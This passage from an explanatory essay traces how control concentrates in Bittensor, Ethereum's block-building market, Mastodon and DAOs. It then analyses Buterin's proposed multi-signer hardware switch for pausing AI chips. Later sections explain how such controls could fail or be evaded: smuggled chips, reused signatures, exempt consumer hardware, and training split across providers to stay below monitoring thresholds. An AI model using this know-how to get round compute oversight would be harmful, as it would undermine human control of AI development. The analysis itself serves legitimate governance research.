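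The system could still remove an owner who has left, which is the problem Covenant AI caused. It offers much less help to miners or token holders who disagree with a rich owner who is still present. Because owners are replaced through the market, whoever can afford the most tokens takes over, even if they know nothing about AI.

All of these changes came through upgrades that the Triumvirate had to sign. In July it also changed the formula for sharing TAO among subnets, from one based on money flowing in and out to one based on an average of the token's price. A subnet owner may cope with either formula, but can't plan far ahead when two key-holders can replace the formula.

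The centre has also gained a more direct power over payments to subnets. In May, a month after Steeves had denied being able to suspend a subnet's payments, TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week* reported that a discretionary decision could now cut off a subnet's supply of new TAO. The developers planned to start with the "most extractive" subnets and later replace discretion with an automatic rule.

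### Steeves's case for waiting

Steeves thinks that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that giving up control too early would lock in a mediocre design. He points out that Bitcoin's inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, ran the network for about two and a half years before leaving. He expects to hand over control of Bittensor within about eighteen months of June 2026.

This argument has some merit. Repairing the ownership rules in August took weeks, whereas a network with no one in charge might have argued about it for a year. But Bitcoin was worth very little when Nakamoto left, while all the TAO in existence was worth $2.1 billion in July 2026. Control over that much money is harder to give up and more attractive to anyone who wants to capture it.

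Steeves also divides the people who respond to his upgrades into believers, skilled builders, and bad actors who use decentralisation as a shield. He doesn't listen to the bad actors. Some of them may well be exploiting the network, but Steeves decides which critics count as bad actors.

The developers had begun redesigning the network's governance by February, before Covenant AI left. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), which they updated in August, lets up to twenty approved people submit proposals. Two of the three Triumvirate members must then agree within seven days. After that, up to 32 reviewers can object: the 16 largest eligible holders on the root network and the 16 owners with the most valuable subnets. If at least 51% of them vote no, the proposal fails.

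Opponents would need votes from 17 of the 32 reviewers to block a proposal. If they didn't gather them within a window of 24 to 48 hours, the proposal would pass automatically. This suits urgent repairs but is a weak check on anything complicated, since reviewers who are undecided or don't respond in time count in favour. The Triumvirate would also have to approve any change to its own membership.

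In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that on-chain governance would arrive that summer, but it was still not running at the start of August. Steeves also wants to remove what he calls extractive teams before he hands over control. Subnet owners will hold half of the reviewers' seats, so by deciding which teams stay, he would also help choose the people meant to check the Triumvirate.

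## Ethereum and Mastodon: how earlier networks became concentrated

Bittensor's founder still controls its upgrades, so its concentration could be temporary. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, and Mastodon, a social network that began in 2016, are much more decentralised. Anyone can run a computer on either network, and no company or foundation can shut either down. Control has still become concentrated among a few participants, mostly those doing jobs that seemed secondary at first.

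Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that efforts to decentralise a function often just move the centre somewhere else, such as the software, the governance or a supporting service. The document came out in 2023 as RFC 9518, in the same series as the internet's technical standards, but it gives only its author's views. Ethereum's market for blocks is a particularly good example of the centre moving, because its designers set it up to prevent concentration.

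### How validators came to buy their blocks

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Since a redesign in September 2022 known as the Merge, it has chosen a validator at random to propose each block, and other validators vote on it. Validators stake ether, the network's currency.

The proposer decides which transactions go into the block and in what order, which can be worth a lot of money. If someone is about to buy a large amount of a token, a trader who buys just before and sells just after makes a profit at that person's expense. Income from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Finding it takes fast computers and specialist knowledge, so big staking firms would have earned more than people with one machine at home, and gradually outgrown them. The research company Flashbots therefore released MEV-Boost, software that lets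 any proposer sell the job to a specialist. A sale goes as follows:

1. Users send their transactions to a public waiting area or privately to a builder.
2. Traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities and send builders bundles of transactions in a fixed order, with a payment attached.
3. Builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have theirs used.
4. A relay checks the blocks, keeps their contents secret, and shows the proposer only a summary of the best one and the bid.
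5. The proposer signs the summary, and the relay releases the full block.

The relay exists because proposers and builders don't trust each other. A proposer who saw a block's contents before signing could copy the profitable trades, and a builder could promise payment and then deliver an invalid block or none at all.

Validators adopted this quickly. *SoK*, a 2026 review of research on MEV, reports that over 85% of blocks came from builders within two months of the Merge. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 92.5% for December 2025. The reform did what its designers wanted, since someone with one machine can now sell a block for about as much as a large firm can, but the competition that worried them moved to the builders.

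### Why a few builders win

In late 2022 no Ethereum block builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024 two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, made 87.7% of the blocks. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) estimates that concentration is about 2.5 times as high among builders as it was among the miners who made Ethereum's blocks before the Merge.

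Private orders explain much of this concentration. Suppose the public transactions waiting for the next block are worth 1 ether to any builder, and one builder also receives private orders worth 0.2. The others can't bid more than 1 without losing money. The builder with the private orders bids slightly more, wins, and keeps nearly 0.2. The others get nothing, even if they bid only 0.001 less. People with valuable orders then prefer the builder that wins most often, because their trades go through sooner, and their orders help that builder win again.

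Zhang and colleagues examined 164,249 streams of orders from September 2023 to August 2025. Only 75 of them went mainly to particular builders, but those 75 brought in 71% of builders' income from trading. Builders had earlier competed on software, which is much easier to copy than a private deal because anyone can study the finished blocks on a public blockchain and work out what a rival is doing.

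Builders also compete on speed, so a hobbyist who can run a validator has little hope of competing as a builder. Prices on other exchanges keep moving until the proposer chooses a block, so a builder that can update its bid at the last moment has better information. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* describes how the top builders moved their machines closer to the relays, while competitive bids at the busiest relay tripled in about two years. Distance also affects the relays. A message takes 38 milliseconds to get from France to Virginia, and *The Geography of Block Building* reports that two relays, Titan and Ultra Sound, run full copies on both sides of the Atlantic and in Japan. *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings*, a post on Flashbots' forum, reports measured median delays of 1 millisecond at Ultra Sound and 279 milliseconds at Flashbots' own relay.

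MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against censorship on Ethereum, showed these shares for a single day in a table it displayed in 2026:

| Rank | Builder, share of blocks | Relay, share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Titan, 53.3% | Ultra Sound, 32.7% |
| 2 | Quasar, 20.6% | Titan, 31.1% |
| 3 | BuilderNet, 10.7% | Aestus, 18.9% |
| 4 | Eureka, 9.1% | bloXroute Regulated, 15.2% |
| 5 | bombora.build, 2.3% | Flashbots, 1.2% |

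The smaller shares vary a lot. Rated's *PBS Landscape*, which covers a different period, puts BuilderNet at 29.9% and Quasar at 15.5%, but it also puts Titan at about half. Titan also runs the second-largest relay, so the largest seller in this auction operates one of the main places where it happens.

Counting blocks understates Titan's lead. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) calculate in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* that Titan takes 80% to 85% of builders' surplus, the money left after paying proposers. Builders later refund some of this to the people who sent the orders, so it isn't all profit. Of the seven accounts that pay the most for priority, four seem to send their orders only to Titan. The investment firm that published the analysis owns part of Titan's parent company, but anyone can check the public data.

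Zhang and colleagues conclude that buying blocks this way inevitably leads to concentration. That may be too strong. Quasar, a new entrant in 2025, won a good share of blocks by selling them at a loss or for no profit. But it hasn't won much of the valuable business, which seems much harder to enter.

One attempt to spread out block building has partly backfired. In 2025 Beaverbuild, which then had about 40% of the market, closed its builder and moved into BuilderNet, a joint project with Flashbots and the software company Nethermind. BuilderNet's members share orders inside secure hardware. Several of Beaverbuild's biggest customers liked the new service less and turned to Titan, a rival builder.

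### Staking pools

Builders fill blocks, but validators vote on which blocks count. Many people who own ether let a pool or an exchange run validators for them. Lido, the largest pool, had about a quarter of all staked ether in 2025, down from nearly a third in 2023. The exchange Coinbase said in March 2025 that it ran validators with 11.4% of staked ether. Together they had a little over a third, which is enough to stop the network from finalizing blocks. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2023) also found stake concentrated among a few validators across ten other blockchains.

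Dozens of separate companies and individuals run the validators behind Lido's share, so a fault at one of them affects only its own part. But holders of Lido's LDO token choose most of those operators and can change the pool's software, so Lido's structure protects it well against breakdowns but less well against capture.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US government tested how easily this system could be controlled, probably without meaning to. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes many people's money so that outsiders can't tell whose is whose, and barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered over $7 billion through the program.

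The Treasury didn't order Ethereum to do anything, and there was nobody to send such an order to. But Flashbots, which ran the dominant relay, refused to pass on blocks containing transactions with the sanctioned addresses, and some other relays did the same. After the Merge, these relays' share of all new blocks passed half in October 2022 and reached 79% on 21 November.

Even then, the transactions went through. If a share c of blocks leaves out a transaction, the transaction waits 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. At 79% that is just under five blocks, or 57 seconds, and at 99% it would be 20 minutes. The actual delays were shorter, partly because 79% was the worst day. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) measured an average wait of about 29 seconds in November 2022, compared with 16 in August. To stop the transactions completely, validators would also have had to reject other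 validators' blocks that contained them, which a majority acting together could have done.

The share fell below half in February 2023. The law hadn't changed, so the fall must have had other causes. Flashbots had published its relay software, which made it easier for others to start relays without the filter. A validator could switch to one by changing a setting, at no cost according to MEV Watch. Blocks that leave out paying transactions are also worth slightly less, which puts a filtering relay at a disadvantage in the auction. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and in March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

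Two relays in the table, bloXroute Regulated and Flashbots, still filter transactions, and together they made 16.4% of deliveries. Censorship has certainly become easier to avoid, but comparing this figure with 79% exaggerates the improvement, because several relays can deliver the same block. On the day measured, there were 18,288 deliveries of 6,468 blocks, and the two filtering relays made 2,992 of those deliveries. Up to 46% of the blocks may therefore have passed through a filter, though most of those probably went through other relays too, and many blocks contain nothing to filter. Builders can also leave transactions out before a block reaches any relay.

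It was also a fairly mild test, because the Treasury never threatened validators directly. If it had, Coinbase and other American firms would probably have complied, and switching relays would not have helped. The resistance to censorship that protected people who wanted privacy for legitimate reasons also protected the North Korean hackers.

### Changing the protocol

Ethereum's developers are working on two changes that would make the network less dependent on relays and builders. Neither was in use on the main network at the start of December 2026.

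The first change, enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), takes over the relay's main jobs (Frances 2026, *Ethereum News*). The proposer puts a builder's commitment into the block, the builder then reveals the contents, and the protocol pays the proposer. A committee of validators records whether the builder did so on time. Proposers would have much less need to trust a relay, but they would still get blocks from the same builders, so ePBS does not address Titan's share.

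ePBS is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which has run since 6 October on Sepolia, a practice copy of Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) show that developers postponed the next trial, on a practice network called Hoodi. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) gives the new date and says there is none yet for the main network. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* expects late January or early February 2027.

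The other change, FOCIL, deals with builders that leave transactions out. For each block, 16 randomly chosen validators would list transactions they had seen waiting. The other validators would vote only for a block that included the listed transactions, unless the block was full. One willing member of the 16 would be enough to get a transaction in. If 79% of validators refused to list a transaction, the chance that all 16 refused would be 0.79¹⁶, or about 2%. A new group would be chosen for the next block. FOCIL would take away the builders' most dangerous power, the ability to exclude transactions, but it wouldn't make the building market less concentrated.

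FOCIL may not arrive soon. Developers had planned it for Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, but some now want to drop it and concentrate on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers. One of them, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, had campaigned for FOCIL. The developers put off the decision at a meeting in late November.

The developers' meetings also concentrate power to some degree. Developers can't force anyone to install an upgrade, but few others are in a position to propose one. Nottingham makes this point about the Merge, which needed central coordination even though most people thought it was a good idea.

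### Mastodon's large servers

Mastodon has no currency and no auctions, so if it has concentrated too, money can't be the only reason networks concentrate. It works a bit like email. Volunteers run thousands of servers, each with its own members and rules, and people can follow accounts on other servers.

Aravindh Raman and colleagues studied 4,328 Mastodon servers in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), using data from April 2017 to July 2018. The largest 5% of servers had 90.6% of the users. Three companies' networks hosted nearly two thirds of all users. Amazon alone hosted more than 30%, although only 6% of servers used it, evidently because a few of those servers were large.

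Raman and colleagues then calculated how many posts would be lost if parts of the network disappeared. Losing the ten servers that held the most posts would remove about 63% of all posts, and losing the ten largest hosting networks would remove about 90%. These are worst cases, because a server also keeps copies of posts by people its members follow. The network's software didn't let users read those copies when the original server was down. If it had, losing the ten servers would have made only about 2% of posts unavailable.

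Small servers can also fail together. On 23 July 2018, 105 of them went offline at once because their security certificates, all from the same free issuer, had expired.

More recent data suggest that newcomers still choose large servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (He, Zia and colleagues, 2023) followed 136,009 people who moved there from Twitter around the time Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. About 96% of them joined the largest quarter of servers. Concentration had not necessarily increased, since the top 5% of servers already had over 90% of users in 2018. In May 2023 Mastodon's official apps began to suggest the developers' own server, mastodon.social, to new users by default. This was a sensible change, because choosing from a long list of servers had put many people off, but it sends newcomers to what is already the largest server.

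A large server can refuse to exchange messages with other servers, though it can't give them orders. Nottingham describes this happening in email, where fighting spam has made it hard to run a small mail server. If a large provider decides that a small one's messages are unwanted, the small one can do little about it. The owner of a large server can also decide not to connect to any others, as with Donald Trump's Truth Social, which runs on Mastodon's software but keeps its users separate from those on other servers.

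Refusing to connect can also be useful. In 2019 Gab, a site popular with the far right, switched to Mastodon's software and was soon one of the largest servers. Nobody could shut it down or take the software back, but most other servers blocked it, so their members didn't have to see its posts. Blocking was a reasonable solution for offensive messages because their harm mostly depended on reaching people, but it would not stop someone from using an open-weight model to write malicious code.

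### Voting with tokens

Lido is a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote on its money and software. Each token usually counts as one vote (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025, *Slaying the Dragon*). Many DAOs vote on an ordinary website because voting on a blockchain is expensive, so somebody then has to carry out the result and may decline to.

The research company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power in several major DAOs, about as concentrated as stake in a typical part of Bittensor. Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer found in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) that a small number of accounts had most of the votes in each of three well-known DAOs, but that these accounts rarely overturned what the other voters wanted.

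Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper. In July 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy proposed that Compound, a lending service, hand over tokens worth about $24 million for the group to invest. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, under Compound's existing rules and without any hacking. There are 10 million Compound tokens, so less than 7% of them were enough to win. After an outcry, the group gave up the money in return for a plan to pay token holders a share of Compound's income.

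### When a cloud company fails

Decentralised services often depend on ordinary cloud companies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted Amazon's data centres in Virginia for most of a day. Coinbase customers couldn't reach their accounts. The fault also hit Infura, a company that connects apps to Ethereum and other blockchains. MetaMask, a popular wallet meant to give people direct control of their money, uses Infura by default, and some of its users saw a balance of zero.

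Ethereum kept adding blocks during the outage, and users' money was still there. Users could get around the problem with little trouble by connecting their wallet to another provider, but those who didn't know how effectively lost access to the blockchain.

A hosting company can also cut off part of a network deliberately. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner, whose terms banned cryptocurrency work, blocked the servers of about 1,000 validators holding over 20% of the stake on the Solana blockchain. Solana kept running because that was less than a third of the stake, but two such companies acting in the same week could have stopped it.

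Nottingham suggests asking how hard it is to switch providers, or to use two at once. Large clouds have plenty of spare machines, but their machines tend to run the same software under the same management, so they can all fail together.

### What it costs to leave

Defenders of these networks can argue that a middleman whom people can leave has much less power than an owner. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could go elsewhere but couldn't take the model with them. When relays began to filter Tornado Cash transactions, validators could use a different relay and stay on Ethereum. Nottingham describes the ability to switch as a core mechanism for controlling centralisation. How well it works depends on what people lose by switching, which varies a lot.

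Ethereum's validators can switch relays for free, but they lose part of their income if they stop using builders altogether. People who send orders can leave a builder just as easily, as some did with Beaverbuild, but they tend to choose builders that receive other valuable orders. Their freedom to leave pushes Titan to keep its service good without making the market less concentrated.

Leaving a staking pool takes longer. Ethereum limits how many validators can stop at once, and in September 2025 the queue was over 40 days long. Lido's customers can avoid the wait by selling their claim on the pool, sometimes at a discount. Since the middle of 2025 they have also been able to delay decisions by LDO holders. If customers lock up claims on 1% of the pool's ether, any decision has to wait at least five days. If they lock up claims on 10%, no decision can take effect until everyone who joined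 the protest in order to leave has withdrawn their ether. This protects customers much better than the right to leave would on its own, because LDO holders can't change the rules while those customers are stuck in the queue.

Someone who objects to Ethereum's rules can copy the whole network. A group did this in 2016, after most users agreed to reverse a large theft. Their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists, but most people and apps stayed on the original network, so it is worth only a tiny fraction as much.

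On Mastodon, people can move to another server and take their followers, but not their old posts. The move also depends on the old server, so people can't move after it has shut down or banned them. *Flocking to Mastodon* found that about 4% of newcomers had changed servers. Perhaps the rest were happy where they were, but when so few people move, the owner of a bad server has little reason to worry about losing users.

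Members of a DAO can sell their tokens, but the price will probably have dropped by the time they know they have lost control, and whoever took over keeps the common funds. Customers of a cloud company can leave easily only if they have already set up a second supplier, and it was too late to do that during the Amazon outage.

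## A pause switch on AI chips held by several parties

People can protect themselves from a bad server or relay by leaving it, but a pause on dangerous AI would fail if anyone who wanted to carry on could opt out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed a pause with no opt-out, enforced by a switch in the world's large AI chips that several international bodies would control jointly.

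### Defensive acceleration

The thinking behind the switch goes back to *My techno-optimism*, an essay Buterin published in November 2023. He believes technology has done enormous good, but some kinds make attack easier and others make defence easier. He wants people to build more of the defensive kind, such as air filters that slow a pandemic, vaccines people can make locally, and software that is hard to hack. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

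Buterin also favours defence for a political reason. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Switzerland, by contrast, can leave most decisions to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The usual argument for giving many people advanced AI assumes that defence will keep pace with attack. Buterin doesn't assume this, but wants people to make it true by choosing carefully what they build.

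Vitalik Buterin distrusts plans to put one body in charge of superintelligent AI, and he found similar distrust in nine small polls across three online platforms. Most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a ten-year monopoly for any company, government or multinational group. But he also doubts that many rival AIs would stay balanced. Ethereum's supporters needed a deliberate campaign to cut the share of validators using one program, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45%, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead too quickly for a campaign like that. Titan's later dominance of Ethereum block building makes his doubt look reasonable.

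His position has changed little since. In February 2026 he contrasted "choosing a positive direction" for AI with accelerating it indiscriminately, according to *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (Neil, 2026). In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

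### Three signatures a week

People who work on AI safety told Buterin that building defences would be a good plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that superintelligence could arrive in about six, so the world also had to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this the most compelling argument against his first essay. His preferred answer is liability, which would make the users of an AI system, and perhaps its developers, pay for the harm it does. If that weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

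Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into AI hardware for industrial use. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The industrial hardware would keep running only if it received a cryptographic signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

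The chips would stop unless someone told them to continue. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal can't reliably reach hidden chips that aren't connected to the internet. His design puts thousands of tiny security blocks in each chip. Each block holds an allowance of operations, which starts at zero, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job that the chip needs in order to work. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

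In March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to halt new AI data centres, Buterin replied that the ability to cut computing power by 90–99% would be better (Basu, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). By November he also favoured slowing construction, calling a slowdown "quite net good" because it would give people time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks (Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). He thought little would be lost, since better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. But algorithms would also keep improving during any pause on hardware, which limits what such a pause can achieve.

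### One signature for every chip

In Petrie's design, each security block generates a random number, and a licence works only for that number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work on a chip. Whoever issues these licences can renew one company's and refuse another's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority issue them, such as a national regulator or a treaty body. Its officials could use renewals to reward friends and punish critics.

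Buterin's signatures would be the same for every device. In effect, the three bodies would publish one short message a week authorising all chips to run, and any owner could copy it. They couldn't approve an American military data centre without also approving a Chinese start-up's. They might still try to send the message secretly to one favoured owner, so Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain, where everyone could find them.

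Buterin cares about this mainly because of armed forces. He considers them the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. A chip that checks one public message treats every owner alike, so officials cannot grant exemptions as they can from a law. He also rejects Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then make China accept limits, preferring to limit everyone equally.

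The drawback is that the signers can't act against anyone in particular. If one developer were training something dangerous, the signers could stop it only by also stopping every hospital and bank that relied on industrial AI chips, so they would probably hesitate until very late. Buterin's scheme also wouldn't help against theft, because smugglers could use the same public message as everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that, with separate certificates, a supplier could switch off a batch of chips that smugglers had diverted.

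A shared message also lacks the protection against reuse that Petrie's random numbers give. It would need a date, and each chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. Otherwise the owner could reuse old messages during a pause.

### Two of three, or all three

Under threshold control, an action needs approval from at least k of n parties. Buterin's rule is three of three. Suppose the signers are independent of each other, and each has a 10% chance of being captured and a separate 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign.

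If all three must sign, a single refusal stops the chips, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Captors could keep the chips running by themselves only if they held all three signers, which has a chance of 0.1³ = 0.1%. If two signatures are enough, two refusals stop the chips and two captured signers can keep them running. Each of these outcomes has a chance of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

| Signatures needed | Chips stop wrongly | Captors can keep chips running alone |
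|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three signatures instead of two lowers the risk from captors by 2.7 percentage points but raises the risk of a wrongful stop by 24.3 percentage points, nine times as much. Buterin's rule is therefore better only if captors running AI through a necessary pause would be more than nine times as bad as a wrongful stop. Someone who thinks the pause might prevent human extinction will easily accept that, but someone who runs a hospital that depends on AI may not.

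A captor might also want to stop the chips, perhaps to hurt a rival or demand money. Under Buterin's rule, one captured signer is enough to do this, so the chance that a captor could stop the chips is 27.1%, compared with 2.8% under a two-of-three rule. The scheme also wouldn't take away any government's existing powers, so the US Commerce Department, which acted alone in June 2026, could still send another letter to Anthropic. A shared switch makes it harder for one country to keep going during a pause, but it doesn't protect against one country ordering a shutdown.

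The weekly interval makes accidental stoppages more likely. If each signer missed one week in a thousand, because of a strike or a broken machine, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 14% if all three signatures were required and 0.02% if any two were enough. Longer-lasting signatures would help. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days to allow time to restore a lost connection, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

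### When signers disagree or fail together

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar deadlock. These guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are secure processors that sit beside AI chips and enforce rules that several parties have approved. If the parties must keep approving updates and can't agree on the next one, every chip could lock. One party could threaten to block an update to extract concessions. A party that had secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips could refuse to approve an update and disable everyone else's.

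The simplest remedy is to let any one party extend the existing rules. If the parties disagree, the chips then keep running under rules that everyone once accepted. This would work badly for Buterin's switch, which has no rules to extend and can only let the chips run or stop them. Letting one signer keep the chips running would raise the risk from captors to the 27.1% in the table's first row.

The arithmetic also assumes that the signers fail independently. If there were a 5% chance that a common cause put all three in the same hands, the risk from captors under three of three would rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. A flaw in the signature method could be such a cause, because anyone able to forge one body's signature could probably forge the others too. The danger is practical. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging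 a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. The three bodies could reduce the risk by each using a different signature method.

### Who controls the signers and the chips

Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips. Buterin asks for three major international bodies, but someone has to decide which bodies qualify and replace any that close. A government that paid for two of them or chose their leaders could influence both.

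Each body would also have to keep its secret key somewhere, and the police there could seize it or stop the staff from using it. If the bodies were in three different countries, any one of those countries could stop the chips, but keeping them running by force would take all three keys. Losing a key would be worse than having it seized, because if no copy survived, the chips could never run again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that thieves could steal.

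The chip maker would also have power over the switch. Petrie wants the public keys built into the circuit so that nobody can change them later. Whoever approves the final design would then decide whose signatures count, and replacing a signer might mean replacing the chips. A manufacturer could also leave the switch out of some chips, for a favoured customer or on its government's orders, which could create the military exemption that Buterin wanted to prevent.

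Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips to check for the switch. Suppose a manufacturer left it out of 10,000 chips in 5 million. A random sample of 300 would have only a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and inspectors would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance. That seems affordable for an international treaty, but it works only if inspectors can choose from all the chips, including any that an army bought in secret.

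FlexHEGs rely more on software, which is easier to correct but also to abuse. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an update needs approval from enough of the parties named in advance, but it may also change the approval rules for later updates. A coalition that had enough votes once could therefore give itself permanent control. Everyone would also have to trust the programmers not to leave a back door. The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed that the rules limit what future rules could do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of his vision are probably infeasible at first, for technical and political reasons.

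### Chip manufacture as a lever

Buterin's scheme spreads a decision over three bodies, but it works only because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar scheme, in which chips would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it. The states in its proposed agreement could require this because the latest chips come entirely from their territory.

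Other plans use the same bottleneck without any signers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Each machine fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle. They want factories to switch to chips that can run approved models but can't practically train new frontier ones, while owners gradually retire the older chips. They think such a pause could last a decade or more. It would spare hospitals and banks the sudden stop in Buterin's plan, but whoever approved the models would become a new centre of power.

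Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent from large cloud companies instead. His advice conflicts directly with the case for distributing AI. It would make it easier for governments to agree on a pause, but also easier for any government with large data centres on its territory to shut down AI by itself.

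Time is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that a way to count the computation on each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as Buterin's critics expected superintelligence to take.

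Chips already in use wouldn't have the switch. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the switch, old chips would make up 1/2ᵗ of the total after t years. A pause could stop 90% of computing power after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. China's work on its own chips makes this harder, because Chinese manufacturers would have to join too.

Governments could pause sooner by cutting the power to data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that outsiders could probably check this from their electricity use or heat. But each government would have to unplug its own data centres, and could spare the ones its army uses.

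### Training on scattered chips

Monitoring and pauses work best when computing power is concentrated in a few large, visible places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe how training over slow connections could spread it out. A developer could split a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the size that regulators watch. A network of volunteers with no coordinator could be even harder to stop, because there would be nobody to send an order to.

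*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents a system for such training, treats this as an advantage. It says a decentralised protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly", where the bottleneck is the concentration of computing power that makes regulation possible. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but they think it could prevent concentration of power and let people train models on private data without handing it over.

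No training network was fully decentralised when the paper was written. The later run that produced Covenant-72B still depended on a validator and on Cloudflare's storage, so a government would have had someone to send an order to.

A switch inside the chip would work wherever the chip was. Participants in Covenant-72B used Nvidia's B200s, which are industrial chips, so Buterin's pause would have stopped them all. But in Pluralis's run, most of the contributors' machines had consumer graphics chips, which he exempts because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops. A run on those chips could continue through the pause. Extending the switch to consumer chips would close this gap, but would also give three distant bodies control over people's own computers, which is the kind of power d/acc is meant to prevent.

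The computing power left over could be substantial. A 90% cut at the end of 2025 would have left about 2 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using. A 99% cut would have left only 200,000. The remaining chips would be scattered among many owners and hard to combine for one training run, but better methods of dispersed training would make combining them easier.

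Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are, watch for signs of large training runs and share what they find. They also favour controls on the chips themselves, but say work on all these measures is too slow. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory a group of chips can have without monitoring. Regulators could also monitor smaller groups of chips, but would then have to inspect many more people. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds a gap in enforcement that is costly to exploit today but growing, and recommends chip registries, memory limits, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

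These measures have to work before a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can yet prove to other countries that every copy of a model has been deleted. The signers would therefore have to stop the world's chips based on a forecast of harm.

### How pressing the problem is

Some researchers think these fears are premature. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even when all of a company's sites are counted together. Governments can track what those companies buy, and cloud companies already know who rents a lot of computing power. If cloud companies shared that information, a customer couldn't easily hide a large training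 run by splitting it among them. Kryś and colleagues also expect the biggest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

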